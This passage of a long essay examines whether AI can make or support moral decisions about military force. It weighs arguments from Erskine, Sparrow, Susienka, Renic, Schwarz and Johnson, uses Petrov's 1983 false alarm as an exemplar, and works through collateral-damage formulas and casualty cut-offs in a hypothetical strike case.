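Toni Erskine, who co-wrote *Computer says, “war”*, reaches a similar verdict on current machines but requires less for moral agency. She argues that states and other formal organisations are moral agents, although they have no feelings, because they can deliberate, reflect on their conduct and act on their conclusions. That is why it makes sense, in her view, to blame a state for a war of aggression. A machine would not need consciousness or emotions either to become what she calls a *synthetic moral agent*.

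A machine would need *reflexive autonomy*, the ability to evaluate and revise the code that guides it and to act for reasons of its own, so that it could have chosen otherwise. The Phalanx, a naval defence system that can find, track and fire on targets by itself, is autonomous only in a much weaker sense. Erskine says that no existing machine qualifies and takes no position on whether one ever could.

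Erskine's standard is a problem for anyone who wants to build a moral agent for war, because a machine that could really choose might choose to break the laws of war. She adds that it would lack some of the motives that restrain people, since it would feel no pain, have no sympathy for the enemy, and gain little from the enemy's restraint in return. An armed force presumably wants software that stays within its instructions, and such software would not be a moral agent by her standard.

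The Gradient's *Reasons to Punish Autonomous Robots* argues that military robots need to understand and respond to human expressions of blame because they will sometimes make mistakes in telling combatants from civilians. Responding to blame might make a robot safer, but it would not satisfy Sparrow, who argues that nothing a machine displays could remove the doubt about whether it feels anything.

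A better reply from supporters such as Omand is that a machine can protect civilians without being a moral agent. Sparrow accepts that designers can build machines that have better or worse effects and show people more or less respect, but he denies that the machines are doing ethics. In his view, the designers or users do all of it, and they remain responsible when a machine encounters a situation they did not foresee. He thinks this may be a strong reason not to use AI when the stakes are high enough.

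### A decision by someone who bears its weight

The arguments so far concern the decision-maker. Susienka, in *Bearing the Moral Weight*, starts from what people owe to those affected by a decision. She argues that defendants facing sentencing and patients facing grave medical decisions deserve a decision by a human being who understands what it will mean for their lives, even if an AI system would reach the same conclusion as human experts.

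Susienka relies on the philosopher Stephen Darwall's concept of "recognition respect", the respect that people deserve simply as persons. She argues that to show it, somebody has to consider the particular individual, endorse the decision and feel its seriousness. An AI system cannot do this. It typically estimates what is likely for people who share certain features with the individual, such as a postcode. Somebody who merely reports its output has not taken responsibility for applying it to this person.

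Susienka deliberately leaves war aside. Doctors and judges have special duties to the people in front of them, but the commander in the launcher case has no such relationship with the residents of the apartment block and will probably never learn their names. In *The Ethics of Responsibility in a World of Military AI* (2026), Elke Schwarz, a political theorist at Queen Mary University of London, offers a way to extend the idea to war. She traces "responsibility" to a Latin word for pledging something in return. In her account, to be responsible is to answer to other people, including everyone affected by the use of force, all of whom must count as human beings and not as data points.

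But much of modern warfare already fails this test. A gunner who fires at map coordinates, for example, does not consider anyone as an individual. Skerker, Purves and Jenkins acknowledge in *Autonomous Weapons Systems and the Moral Equality of Combatants* that critics have struggled to explain why it should matter morally whether a machine or a human combatant does the killing. They ask whether the usual concerns differ from those about long-distance weapons that humans guide. In an earlier article, *Robots and Respect*, Sparrow defends the intuition that something is wrong with letting machines choose targets, but grants that the case for allowing it in restricted settings is stronger than critics usually admit.

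The residents might also care more about surviving than about who decides. Susienka allows that people who have suffered from biased courts might reasonably prefer an AI judge, and that society may sometimes have to accept the loss she describes. Still, on her argument, a force can wrong people in a way that casualty figures would not show. If it arranges its work so that nobody ever thinks about the people near a target, whether it uses software or a map, it fails to respect them even when the strike is lawful and misses them.

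### Tragedy and the limits of foresight

Decisions to go to war raise a different problem because they depend on predictions. Renic (2026), in *AI-optimized violence and the suffocation of moral and political wisdom*, examines two principles that seem well suited to software, as both appear to require estimating a probability. The first is that a state should not start a war without a reasonable prospect of success. The second discourages limited force, such as a single missile strike, when it is likely to escalate into open war.

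Neil Renic, who teaches military ethics at the University of New South Wales, accepts that people often make these predictions badly. Leaders have repeatedly overestimated their chances of victory and underestimated the losses. Experts have also underestimated a country's chances, as in 2022, when many in Russia and the West expected Ukraine to fall quickly. Leaders have also started wars out of revenge, fear and frustration. Renic takes seriously the hope that software without these passions might do better.

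He gives two kinds of reason for doubting it. The first is that the predictions will often be poor. One public index ranks 145 armed forces by factors such as equipment, money and geography, and AI might improve such measurements. But wars also depend on morale, will and luck, which nobody can measure reliably. Past wars are also a weak guide, because success means something different in each. For Ukraine it could mean recovering Crimea, recovering the land lost since 2022, or surviving as an independent state.

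He is more worried that prediction distracts people from the right questions. In Vietnam, American officials relied on statistics and enemy body counts and paid too little attention to Vietnamese history and culture. In Libya in 2011, software could easily have predicted, correctly, that NATO would defeat the Gaddafi government. The country then fell apart politically, and slave markets later appeared on its coast. A forecast of victory would not have covered any of this unless somebody had asked what would happen afterwards.

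Renic wants leaders to have a *tragic sensibility*, which means accepting that foresight is limited, uncertainty is permanent, unrestrained ambition is dangerous and force cannot remedy every injustice. He fears that confident predictions will weaken this attitude, and that leaders will come to see war as an engineering problem.

Renic's examples do not establish that AI in particular has this effect. Officials misused numbers in Vietnam and asked too narrow a question in Libya, both without AI. A well-designed program might even encourage humility by showing how widely its forecasts vary or by prompting leaders to consider the years after a victory. Renic himself cites Holmes and Wheeler, who think that combining AI analysis with human empathy could reduce the risk of escalation in a nuclear crisis. His prediction about leaders' attitudes is plausible, but it rests on historical analogy,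 not on studies of leaders who have used such systems.

### Deliberation takes time

Schwarz's best-known criticism is about speed. In Al Jazeera's *Can AI systems make moral decisions in war?* (July 2026), she says that moral and legal deliberation takes time and requires a different way of thinking about action. Armed forces that adopt AI to strike faster and at greater scale are therefore giving up some of that deliberation. She argues that just war theory exists to make people hesitate before they kill, not to serve as a checklist.

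Supporters can reply that faster software could leave more time for moral thought. Suppose the commander's staff would normally spend 10 of the 12 minutes finding out which aircraft are available. If software did this in seconds, the officers would have time for the eight-minute drone pass and could discuss the strike while they waited.

So the effect of speed depends on what a force does with the time it saves. The reported thousand strikes on the first day of the war with Iran suggest that the United States used at least some of that time to strike more targets. One of them was the school in Minab, where more than 150 people died, most of them children. According to Al Jazeera, Bloomberg traced the error to outdated satellite intelligence. If this is right, more time to check might have saved those people. But the error would not show that a machine reasons badly about morality, because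 an old image could mislead human staff too.

Schwarz also makes arguments that do not depend on speed. She describes ethics as a social practice among people who take one another's vulnerability seriously, and says that a computational system has no concept of what a human life means. She rejects the hope that software could restrain a ruthless army, because an army that wants more violence will ignore the software's limits. This is a serious problem for Arkin's governor, which restrains only forces that choose to install it and set its limits honestly. In her September essay, she adds that work on "responsible AI" concentrates on legal compliance, although not everything lawful is ethical. She would rather ask whether current developments are making the future more violent.

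### If the machine were always right

A machine that always gave the right answer would remove much of this criticism. The anti-codifiability thesis would be irrelevant in practice, since nobody would need to know whether the machine had learned rules or something else. It would also remove Renic's concerns about biased data, invented facts and unreliable forecasts, and Schwarz's argument that language models do not belong in targeting because they will inevitably produce false information. These objections concern how systems perform, though not all of them depend on present technology. Better models may invent fewer facts, but no model will make the outcome of a war fully predictable.

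The argument from speed would also be much weaker. If the answer were certain to be right, officers would not need to deliberate to find it. They would need another reason to take their time, such as Susienka's view that somebody should feel the seriousness of the decision.

Her argument would remain, along with Sparrow's about remorse and the one from Purves and colleagues about acting for the right reasons, because none of them assumes that the machine makes mistakes. Part of Renic's argument would remain too, since a correct answer to a narrow question can still lead to disaster, as Libya shows.

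The arguments that would apply even to a machine that was always right are not necessarily the most important in practice. Purves and colleagues and Susienka both accept that other considerations can outweigh theirs. If a machine reliably saved many civilians whom human commanders would have killed, it would be hard to tell the victims' families that having a human decide was worth the extra deaths. The objections about performance apply to every system that armed forces can actually buy. Nobody has a set of correct proportionality judgements to test a machine against, so a force could not confirm that a machine was always right even if it were.

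### Advice is different from decision

When software only advises, a person still makes the decision. The commander in the launcher case can act for moral reasons, feel remorse and answer for the strike. The software therefore does not need to be a moral agent, just as a legal textbook can contain good advice without being one.

Sparrow's argument goes further, because Adam's app also only gives advice. Sparrow thinks the force of moral advice depends partly on who gives it. Someone who has faced a similar choice can stand behind their words, but a machine cannot, so it can advise only as a book does. He accepts that facts help people make moral decisions, and that explaining a concept such as expected utility can too, whoever explains it. By his standard, software could usefully report a one in five chance that the launcher is a decoy, or that a drone pass is possible, but it could not relieve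 the commander of the choice by recommending a strike.

The contrast between Adam and Brian is also less sharp in a headquarters. Adam is deciding about his own father, whereas a commander holds an office that another officer may take over at the next change of shift. The legal standard, what a reasonable commander would have done, is also fairly impersonal. Commanders listen to legal advisers mainly for their knowledge of the law, and only partly because of the lives those advisers have led. A machine's advice might deserve some weight for the same reason, if somebody had shown that it was reliable.

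The arguments about reasons and respect apply to how a commander uses advice. A commander who approves the strike because the launcher threatens a city, after considering the people next door, acts for moral reasons, but one who approves it only because it tops the list does not clearly do so, even though a human has formally decided. Susienka doubts that a human signature is enough, because people who supervise such systems may be reluctant to overrule them.

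Renic's and Schwarz's arguments apply most directly, since neither depends on who gives the final order. Renic is writing about decision support, and a system that never fires a weapon can still set the pace and determine which questions leaders discuss. He recommends that governments preserve some "slack", meaning time and room to weigh political, legal and moral considerations even when this reduces efficiency, and that they test systems for the points at which people lose the inclination or ability to overrule the software. He does not conclude that governments must keep AI out of these decisions altogether.

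## The case for software that supports human moral reasoning

Some writers accept that a machine should not make moral decisions about force but still want software to help the person who does. The commander would still decide, and the software would show, for example, which duties apply or which option nobody has considered. The fullest statement of this view is *Can AI behave ethically during military crises?* (2026) by James Johnson, who studies strategy at the University of Aberdeen.

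### Software as a participant

Johnson calls decision-support systems "active participants in an evolving decision ecology", because they influence how people understand a crisis before anyone chooses what to do. In an earlier commentary for the European Leadership Network, a security policy group, he similarly warned that if armed forces automate their decision cycle, AI will in effect become a strategic actor, perhaps without anyone intending it.

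Johnson's *GenAI and Synthetic Foresight at the Brink* (2026) describes how leaders in a nuclear crisis could use generative AI to simulate what an adversary intends and how the crisis might escalate. Johnson fears that unlikely paths to war would start to seem normal, and that leaders would read hostile intentions into an adversary because the software's output sounded certain. A forecast could also help bring about what it predicts. If a program forecasts an attack and the government puts its missiles on alert, the other side might see this and prepare its own missiles, which would make the forecast look correct.

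A human analyst's forecast could have the same effect, so the argument does not require software to have a mind. Software's influence on decisions also varies. *Human-Machine Interaction and Human Agency in the Military Domain* (2025) describes agency as distributed between people and machines along a spectrum. A program that calculates fuel use leaves the commander nearly all the choice, while one that recommends a single strike with a deadline leaves much less.

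Officers who hear software called a "participant" may trust it as they would a colleague. Johnson lists anthropomorphism, treating machines as if they were people, among the dangers of these systems. Yet his June 2026 conference paper, also called *Can AI behave ethically during military crises?* (2026), urges institutions to treat them as "shared cognitive entities", which carries the same risk. Johnson could make his argument with only the weaker claim that the software affects the decision.

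### Duties, consequences and exemplars

Johnson's hybrid framework combines constraints from duty-based ethics, consequentialist reasoning, and virtue ethics, which it brings in through exemplars. In the launcher case, the software might first apply the duties, excluding any attack aimed at civilians and pointing out that a drone pass might be a feasible precaution. It would then compare the likely consequences of the remaining options. Finally, it would show the commander how someone with good judgement had handled a similar decision.

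A hybrid is attractive because each tradition makes up for a weakness in another. Duties would rule out deliberate killings that a calculation of consequences might favour, and the calculation would help to compare unintended deaths. An exemplar may help the commander notice something that both the duties and the calculation leave out.

The conference paper builds on Moor's levels of ethical machine. Software that represented all three kinds of consideration would be an explicit ethical agent at most, and the commander would remain the full ethical agent. This partly answers a doubt Johnson himself raised in his earlier commentary, where he warned that coding ethics into military AI could smooth over moral tensions without removing them, and asked whose moral codes the designers should use. A framework that leaves the decision to a person does not have to resolve every tension, but someone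 still has to choose the moral codes it uses.

Arkin's governor already had prohibitions and estimates of harm, and his responsibility adviser showed operators past missions with ethicists' verdicts. Johnson adds a theory of why past examples should guide moral judgement.

### How exemplarism works

Exemplarism, developed by the American philosopher Linda Zagzebski, starts with good people, whereas many moral theories start with a definition of goodness or right action and then ask who satisfies it. Zagzebski borrows the idea of direct reference from the philosophy of language, which holds that some words get their meaning from the things they refer to rather than from a definition. People could use the word "water" correctly before anyone knew its chemistry, because they could point to some and mean "stuff like that". In the same way, they can point to an honest person before they can define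 honesty.

People find exemplars through admiration. *One Formalization of Virtue Ethics via Learning* (2018) lists saints, sages and heroes as the kinds of people Zagzebski has in mind. Someone sees a person act, admires them, and then studies them to learn which traits led to the action. This process is meant to resemble scientific investigation. Further study can reveal more about a trait, or show that the person did not deserve the admiration and so is no longer an exemplar.

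*Toward the Engineering of Virtuous Machines* (Govindarajulu, Bringsjord and Ghosh, 2018) translates this account into a logic that a computer can run. The method has five steps.

1. A programmer assigns a numerical value to each state of the world. The value of an action is the value of the states it starts minus the value of the states it ends, added up over every later moment until a chosen cut-off.
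2. An agent admires another agent's action if the action pleases it and it believes the action's value is greater than zero.
3. If the same agent's actions trigger admiration a set number of times, that agent becomes an exemplar.
4. The learner looks for a type of action that the exemplar performs in several situations and finds what those situations have in common. The common situation and the action together make up a trait.
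5. The learner adopts the trait, and performs the action whenever that situation arises.

The team tested the method in a simulated market where a seller truthfully described one new item and one old one. The program learned to describe items truthfully, and took 3.6 seconds to answer correctly about another item. But the researchers had told the program that the seller was an exemplar, so the test did not show that it could identify one on its own.

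The first step also reverses Zagzebski's order. She uses admired people to find out what is good, whereas the program needs values for what is good before it can identify anyone as admirable. Govindarajulu and colleagues acknowledge that they have not settled where those values come from, or how the method should deal with uncertainty. The source of the values matters in a hybrid framework, because using the exemplars would only repeat the consequentialist calculation if the program had selected them with the same numbers.

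### Stanislav Petrov's decision in 1983

Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, the Soviet lieutenant colonel Stanislav Petrov was on duty in a bunker near Moscow that monitored early-warning satellites. The system reported that the United States had launched a missile, and then four more. Petrov told his superiors that it was a false alarm.

Petrov later said he was far from certain that the alarm was false, but he expected a real first strike to involve hundreds of missiles, not five. The satellite system was also new, and ground radar had detected nothing. He was right. Sunlight reflecting off high clouds had set off the alarm. Petrov did not control any missiles, and nobody knows what Soviet leaders would have done if he had reported an attack.

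*AI In The Line Of Fire* cites this alarm, along with an American one in 1979 and a Russian one in 1995, to show that human judgement is irreplaceable in preventing catastrophe. Petrov is therefore an obvious candidate for an exemplar, but the method of Govindarajulu and colleagues would have trouble learning from him. The method values an action by the states that the action starts or ends, and a war that never happens is neither started nor ended. A programmer would have to add a state such as "a false alarm is in force" for Petrov to end. The same difficulty would arise with many admirable decisions in war, because they are decisions not to attack.

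Finding what several cases have in common creates a worse problem. In 1979, 1983 and 1995, a warning system indicated a possible attack and people held back. A program might derive the rule that people should always hold back when a system reports an attack, which would be terrible if the attack were real. Adding "when the alarm is false" would fix the rule but make it useless, since nobody knows at the time whether it is.

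The commander needs to know why Petrov decided as he did. Software could store his reasons as questions and show the answers for 1983 beside the facts of the new case.

| Question | Petrov in 1983 | The launcher |
| --- | --- | --- |
| How reliable is the identification? | A new satellite system, which he did not fully trust | A 0.8 chance that the launcher is genuine |
| Does the pattern fit a real threat? | No, he expected far more missiles | The commander would have to ask an analyst |
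| Can another source check it? | Yes, ground radar | Yes, a drone pass in 8 minutes |
| What would a mistaken attack cost? | Possibly a nuclear war | 6 expected deaths |
| What would waiting cost? | Less time to respond to a real strike | A 1 in 4 chance that the launcher leaves |

This would be useful even though the cases are very different. It would bring up the drone pass and show that nobody has yet asked whether the launcher's position makes sense, but it would not tell the commander that waiting is right. Some of Petrov's judgement may be impossible to store. Chatham House's *Uncertainty and complexity in nuclear decision-making* describes nuclear decisions as a mixture of reasoning, intuition, bias and random variation, and Petrov spoke of a gut feeling.

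### Software that raises objections

Software could also support moral reasoning without exemplars, by arguing against the staff's plan. The American intelligence research agency IARPA's REASON programme is developing software to comment on analysts' draft reports, suggesting evidence they have overlooked and identifying strengths and weaknesses in their arguments. Similar software for the launcher case might point out that the plan contains no estimate of how many people are home in the apartment block at that hour.

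People can do this too, and some organisations encourage it. After an inquiry criticised the British government's decision to join the 2003 invasion of Iraq, the Ministry of Defence published a handbook telling staff that anyone may challenge a plan. But a junior officer who objects may worry about annoying a superior, especially when there are only minutes to decide. An automatic objection would not put anyone's career at risk, but a program is easier for a commander to ignore than a respected colleague is.

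Objections do not always favour restraint. In 1976 Team B, a group of outside experts, challenged the CIA's estimates of Soviet military power. The agency revised them upwards, although much of what Team B claimed later proved exaggerated. Before the invasion of Iraq, a Pentagon office offered an alternative to the CIA's intelligence. Douglas Feith, the official responsible, said it was healthy to criticise the agency, while Senator Carl Levin accused the office of manipulating intelligence to support the policy. A government that wanted a war could likewise set its software to object only to the arguments against one. The software would be more trustworthy if it had to challenge every option, including doing nothing.

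### Learning from past decisions

Toni Erskine's view that states can reflect on their conduct implies that they can also learn from it. A state learns in this sense when it examines what it did and changes its rules or procedures in ways that last after the people involved have left. For example, the British inquiry into Iraq concluded that the government had gone to war before exhausting the peaceful options and that Saddam Hussein had not posed an imminent threat. Officials then reviewed how departments share advice and question assumptions.

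Britain's Iraq Inquiry reported in 2016, seven years after the prime minister announced it and thirteen years after the invasion. Software could make such reviews faster by recording each forecast when an official makes it, along with the evidence, the stated confidence and any objections. It could later compare the forecasts with what happened. If past predictions of a short war had usually been wrong, ministers considering another such prediction could see that before they decided.

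The same technology could make learning harder. A model trained on a state's past decisions tends to repeat the assumptions behind them, and if nobody can explain why it made a forecast, an inquiry will struggle to find out what went wrong. Officials might also hold fewer reviews if they thought the software was already reviewing past decisions. A searchable record of those decisions avoids most of these problems, so it seems a better aid to learning than a model that uses the record to recommend the next decision.

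### Practice before a crisis

Training is probably the safest place to use exemplars, because a trainee can spend an afternoon on the Petrov case and make mistakes without endangering anyone. *Assessing Algorithmic Influence In Military Education* argues that the question for training is whether AI strengthens or weakens practical wisdom, including officers' ability to justify their actions.

The danger is moral deskilling, in which people lose practised moral judgement by relying on a system that supplies the answer. The Australian Army Research Centre describes pessimists who fear that soldiers will lose their ability to make ethical decisions under pressure if software makes those decisions for them, and that soldiers will take less care if they can blame the software when something goes wrong.

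How the software presents the exemplar would therefore matter. The philosopher Julia Annas, whose work Govindarajulu and colleagues draw on, compares becoming virtuous to learning the piano. A beginner follows instructions and only later, through experience and reflection, understands the reasons for them. Listening to recordings alone would not teach a beginner to play. Trainees would likewise probably learn more if they had to decide and explain their choice before the program showed them what Petrov did.

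### Choosing the exemplars

An armed force that builds such software will probably choose the exemplars itself, and it may choose badly. Petrov's service did not treat him as a hero. He said his superiors reprimanded him for failing to fill in the log during the alarm, and the public did not hear of the incident until after the Soviet Union collapsed. If the Soviet military had collected model decisions in 1984, it would probably have left his out. Other armies have admired commanders who won by brutal methods.

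*Controlling Command* (Giordano and Annett, 2026) warns that AI's apparent neutrality can hide moral disengagement, and calls for a framework that recognises the diversity of values around the world while setting shared norms. Under such a framework, lawyers, civilians and allies could help choose the exemplars. A vote alone would not be enough to identify good ones. Govindarajulu and colleagues define a virtuous agent as one whom a set number of others regard as an exemplar, but a cruel general with enough admirers could meet that definition. Zagzebski's theory has a better safeguard because it requires people to keep studying an exemplar and allows them to change their minds.

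Knowing how a case ended also distorts the choice. People admire Petrov partly because he was right. On 7 December 1941, radar operators in Hawaii reported a large group of aircraft, and the officer who took the call told them not to worry. He assumed they were American bombers due from California, but they were Japanese aircraft on their way to attack Pearl Harbor. Like Petrov, he had received a warning from a new system and decided it did not indicate an attack.

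Near misses with nuclear weapons are particularly misleading because every known case ended without a nuclear war. Commanders who studied only these cases would conclude that restraint always works. Including Pearl Harbor would correct this and encourage them to compare how the two officers reasoned. Petrov had evidence against the warning, while the officer in Hawaii relied on a plausible assumption that he did not check. Commanders would learn more from this comparison than from either case alone, though they still would not learn how much evidence is enough to dismiss a warning.

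Some new cases will not resemble any past case. A program can always find the closest match, so it should also be able to report when that match is poor.

### When the parts disagree

In the launcher case, suppose the chance that the launcher leaves during the drone pass is 1 in 2 instead of 1 in 4. An immediate strike would still cause 6 expected deaths. If the commander waits and the launcher is genuine, a strike that kills 6 people and an escape that kills 12 on average (0.3 × 40) are equally likely, which gives an average of 9 deaths. Multiplying by the 0.8 chance that the launcher is genuine gives 7.2 expected deaths. The calculation favours striking now, but Petrov's example favours waiting, and the duty to verify targets may too.

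A designer could rank the three parts in a fixed order, with duty first. The software would then give a clear answer, but somebody would still have to judge whether the duty applied, because which precautions are "feasible" depends on the circumstances. In Petrov's case, software that treated obedience to procedure as a duty might have recommended reporting the attack. *Responsibility in Machine Age Warfare* (2026) warns against confusing rule-following with judgement in this way.

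Another method is to give each part a numerical weight and add up the scores. This also produces an answer, but it turns duties and exemplars into more quantities to trade against lives, which removes the reason for using a hybrid.

Software would best fit Johnson's aim by showing the commander the disagreement and leaving it unresolved. One objection is that a commander with 12 minutes needs an answer. A commander might also pick whichever theory supports what they already wanted to do, so having three would only provide more excuses.

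Supporters can reply that human advisers disagree too, and that commanders are better off knowing about the disagreement. If all three parts favoured the same option, the commander could decide quickly and save the time for harder cases. Requiring commanders to record why they followed one part over another would make excuses easier to detect. *Responsibility in Machine Age Warfare* adds that every option in war may cause harms that leave "moral residue", so software that always announced a correct answer would misrepresent the choice. These replies are reasonable, but supporters who make them accept that the framework helps people think about a dilemma but does not solve it.

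### Whether structure already steers

The most awkward objection for Johnson follows from his own premise that software is an active participant that influences how people think. If that is true, software that structures moral reasoning will also influence people's moral conclusions. A display that begins with the 40 people who might die in the city may lead a commander towards a strike, while one that begins with the apartment block may lead the commander away from it, even if both contain the same facts. *Autonomy by Design* (Buijsman, Carter and Bermúdez, 2025) treats this as a question about professional autonomy, because AI support can affect people's ability to govern their own actions within their field of skill.

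The effect will also differ between people. In *Foxes And Hedgehogs In Human-Machine Nuclear Decision-Making* (2026), Johnson uses the psychologist Philip Tetlock's distinction between "foxes", who think flexibly and in probabilities, and "hedgehogs", who hold firmly to a doctrine. He expects the two to trust, question or override the same advice in different situations. A fox might treat Petrov as one case among several, while a hedgehog might conclude from his case that warnings are usually false, or dismiss it because it does not fit the doctrine.

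Johnson's supporters can answer that no alternative is neutral. A legal adviser who speaks first also steers the discussion, as does software that ranks strikes by how soon each could happen. A designer can at least make the software's moral influence visible and let users change it. The June paper's proposals for recording disagreement and keeping an audit trail have a similar purpose.

This answer counters the claim that support must be neutral, but it also weakens the distinction between supporting a judgement and replacing it. A commander may reason carefully about every question on the screen and still miss a question the designers left out. Armed forces could test for these effects in exercises by giving similar officers the same case with the questions in a different order, or with no questions, and comparing their decisions.

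## Whether the weighing of lives and military gain can be written down

A program that adds up expected deaths usually counts each one the same, whether the commander's bomb or the enemy's missile causes it. Many people think killing someone is worse than failing to save someone, and a program can reflect that only if somebody assigns a moral weight to the difference. The law also requires weighing civilian harm against military advantage. Omand thinks commanders can express such judgements as numbers, but critics disagree. Armed forces have estimated civilian casualties for decades, so one side of the legal comparison already has numbers.

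### From Vietnam to casualty limits

In Vietnam, American officials relied partly on statistics from the Hamlet Evaluation System, which from 1967 turned reports about enemy presence and government control into scores for villages. Many of the inputs were opinions, and officials manipulated some of the data. Critics later used the term "McNamara fallacy", after the defence secretary Robert McNamara, for the mistake of relying on what can be measured and treating everything else as unimportant. Early methods for estimating collateral damage dealt mainly with buildings, and estimates of civilian deaths came later.

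Fixed limits on those deaths began with a failed attempt to kill the Taliban leader Mullah Omar on 7 October 2001, according to Defense Daily, a trade publication. Peter Gersten, who ran the drone team, recalls that Omar walked to his car with four other people. Gersten was sure they were bodyguards, but a military lawyer in Florida said nobody could prove it, and Omar drove away. Some months later CENTCOM held a conference to set numbers in advance. Gersten says commanders wanted a figure they could show to lawyers who questioned a strike. This is one officer's recollection, but it suggests that a limit can be used to permit strikes as well as to restrain them.

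During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, the limit was 30 non-combatant deaths. By 2011 the military called such a limit a *non-combatant casualty cut-off value*. It was zero for most targets during much of the Obama administration, until commanders received more freedom at the end of 2016. The Pentagon dropped the cut-offs in 2018, and a spokesman said it had found them neither effective nor useful. Marc Garlasco, a former Pentagon targeting specialist, told Defense Daily that the Pentagon had replaced them with a broader effort that included training, tracking casualties and investigating strikes. *The Pentagon is About to Make a Big Mistake on Civilian Harm* (Finkelstein, 2025) reports that by March 2025 the Pentagon had marked for elimination both its plan for this work and the centre responsible for it.

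### How an analyst arrives at six deaths

The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *No-Strike and the Collateral Damage Estimation Methodology* (2015), which a classified version has since replaced, explains how American analysts made their estimates. An analyst first drew a hazard zone around the target and checked whether anything civilian was inside it. If so, the analyst tried a more restricted attack, such as a guided bomb with a delayed fuse that explodes underground. If civilians were still at risk, the analyst estimated casualties for each building with this formula:

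casualties = (affected floor area in square feet ÷ 1,000) × people per 1,000 square feet × casualty factor

The number of people came from tables by region, building type and time of day. The casualty factor was either 1 or 0.25. For a building hit by a guided bomb with a delayed fuse, it was 1 if any part of the building lay in the inner half of the hazard radius, and 0.25 if the building touched only the outer half.

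Suppose the apartment block in the launcher case has 12,000 square feet of floor space and half of it is in the outer part of the zone. If the table gives 4 people per 1,000 square feet at night, the estimate is 6 × 4 × 0.25 = 6 casualties. The example's toll of six deaths counts each casualty as a death. If a corner of the building were a few feet closer and lay in the inner half of the zone, the same formula would give at least 24.

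### What the threshold decides

Under the 2015 instruction, the defense secretary or the president had to approve any strike with an estimate above the cut-off, unless they had delegated that authority. Strikes at or below the cut-off could be approved at a lower level. Gersten says that he sometimes woke General Lloyd Austin, then head of CENTCOM, to ask for a limit of 15, and that Austin always told him to do what he thought best.

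The Joint Chiefs of Staff listed whether the harm was excessive as a separate question from the cut-off, and told commanders to consider the estimate alongside other factors. With a cut-off of 30, an attack that kills two civilians to destroy a broken truck could still be unlawful, and an attack with an estimate far above 30 could be lawful if the target were important enough.

### The launcher case with a moral weight

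Let *w* be the moral weight of a death caused by one's own strike, relative to a death one fails to prevent. If *w* is 1, the two count the same, and if *w* is 2, killing one person counts as much as failing to save two. The commander has three options:

- *Strike now.* The strike kills 6 people on average whether or not the launcher is genuine, so the weighted total is **6w**.
- *Wait for the drone, then strike only a genuine launcher.* There is a 0.75 chance that the launcher stays and a 0.8 chance that it is genuine, so the commander strikes with probability 0.6. That adds 0.6 × 6w = 3.6w. There is also a 0.25 × 0.8 = 0.2 chance that a genuine launcher escapes. It then has a 0.3 chance of killing 40 people, which adds 0.2 × 0.3 × 40 = 2.4. The total is **3.6w + 2.4**.
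- *Never strike.* A genuine launcher may fire on the city, so the total is 0.8 × 0.3 × 40 = **9.6**.

Striking now and waiting are equally good when 6*w* = 3.6*w* + 2.4, which gives *w* = 1. Waiting and never striking are equally good when 3.6*w* + 2.4 = 9.6, which gives *w* = 2. Striking now is therefore best when *w* is below 1, waiting is best between 1 and 2, and never striking is best above 2.

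| Value of *w* | Strike now | Wait for the drone | Never strike | Lowest total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 3 | 4.2 | 9.6 | Strike now |
| 1 | 6 | 6 | 9.6 | Strike now and wait tie |
| 1.5 | 9 | 7.8 | 9.6 | Wait |
| 3 | 18 | 13.2 | 9.6 | Never strike |

The sensor data do not supply *w*. A simple utilitarian would set it at 1 and find no difference between striking now and waiting. Someone who believes killing is worse than letting die would choose a higher number, but that belief alone does not establish whether it should be 1.2 or 5. A government that put its own citizens ahead of the people in the apartment block might choose a number below 1. A designer who just added up deaths would be setting *w* at 1, perhaps without noticing that this was a moral choice.

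Suppose the rules also set a limit of 5 expected civilian deaths. If officers apply this limit to each plan as a whole, it rules out striking now, which causes 6 deaths on average, but allows waiting, which causes 3.6. Waiting then becomes the best option for any *w* below 2.

Officers would more naturally apply the limit to each strike. Once the drone has confirmed the launcher, the strike is again expected to kill 6 people, so the limit excludes it too. If nobody may exceed the limit, the commander can never strike, whatever the value of *w*, and the expected toll in the city is 9.6. If the limit only determines who must approve, as the American cut-off did, the commander can use the eight minutes of the drone pass to call a superior. A limit of 6 would not have excluded anything, so the choice between 5 and 6 matters as much here as the choice of *w*.

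### Where the example simplifies the law

The calculation compares only deaths, so it omits parts of the civilian harm and military advantage that the law requires an attacker to weigh. Destroying the launcher has military value beyond the lives it might save in the city, since the launcher could also fire at troops or airfields. Civilian harm also includes injuries and property damage.

The calculation also treats the drone pass as optional. A commander whose *w* is below 1 skips it, but the law requires the commander to verify the target if feasible, regardless of *w*. Some lawyers regard proportionality as a final check on the harm still expected after all feasible precautions. On that view, the commander should first decide whether the drone pass is feasible, then ask whether 6 deaths would be excessive.

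The 0.8 chance that the launcher is genuine also raises a legal question. The Pentagon's law of war manual, as quoted by Lawfare, requires commanders to presume that a person or object is protected unless the available information indicates a military objective. The quoted passage sets no percentage, but a program would need one, and whoever chose it would be interpreting the law.

### Numbers that people can criticise

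Defenders of explicit weights can accept all this and still argue that a written number is better than a hidden one. In the launcher case, a commander who cares only about these deaths and strikes at once has acted as if *w* were no more than 1. If the number is on the screen, a legal adviser can ask why the people in the apartment block count for less than the people in the city. Written weights would also let a force check whether two officers apply the same standard.

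Some people who work to protect civilians wanted to keep the cut-offs for similar reasons. Sarah Holewinski of Human Rights Watch told Defense Daily that without a cut-off, or something like it, nothing forces commanders to discuss how many civilian deaths are acceptable. Chris Woods, then director of the monitoring group Airwars, said there was strong evidence that lower cut-offs led to less civilian harm. This is plausible, though a force that sets a low cut-off may also take more care in other ways. David Deptula, a retired general, replied that a cut-off of zero gives an enemy such as Islamic State more time to commit atrocities. In the launcher case, the harm he describes corresponds to the 9.6 deaths expected if nobody strikes.

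People can correct a casualty estimate only if they compare it with what happened. Garlasco said the American military had stopped ground investigations in 2015 and never checked predicted deaths against actual deaths. When he worked on targeting for Iraq in 2003, the team used old census figures. The Pentagon said it was generally not practical to measure how well a particular tool reduced casualties. Larry Lewis, the former adviser on civilian harm, strongly disagreed and said predicted and actual harm did differ.

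Better records would improve the estimate of 6 deaths, but they would not correct *w*. An investigation can establish that a strike killed nine people, but not that each of those deaths should have counted 1.5 times as much as a death in the city. People can correct a moral weight only by arguing about it. Writing the weight down helps them do that, though this is a smaller advantage than defenders might hope for.

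### No common unit

Critics object that military advantage and civilian harm are *incommensurable*, meaning that they share no unit of measurement. The launcher calculation avoided this problem by counting only deaths. To apply the legal rule as a formula, someone would have to define a unit of military advantage and choose a number, *k*, for how many civilian deaths one unit can justify. A program would then classify the harm as excessive if civilian deaths exceeded *k* times the advantage.

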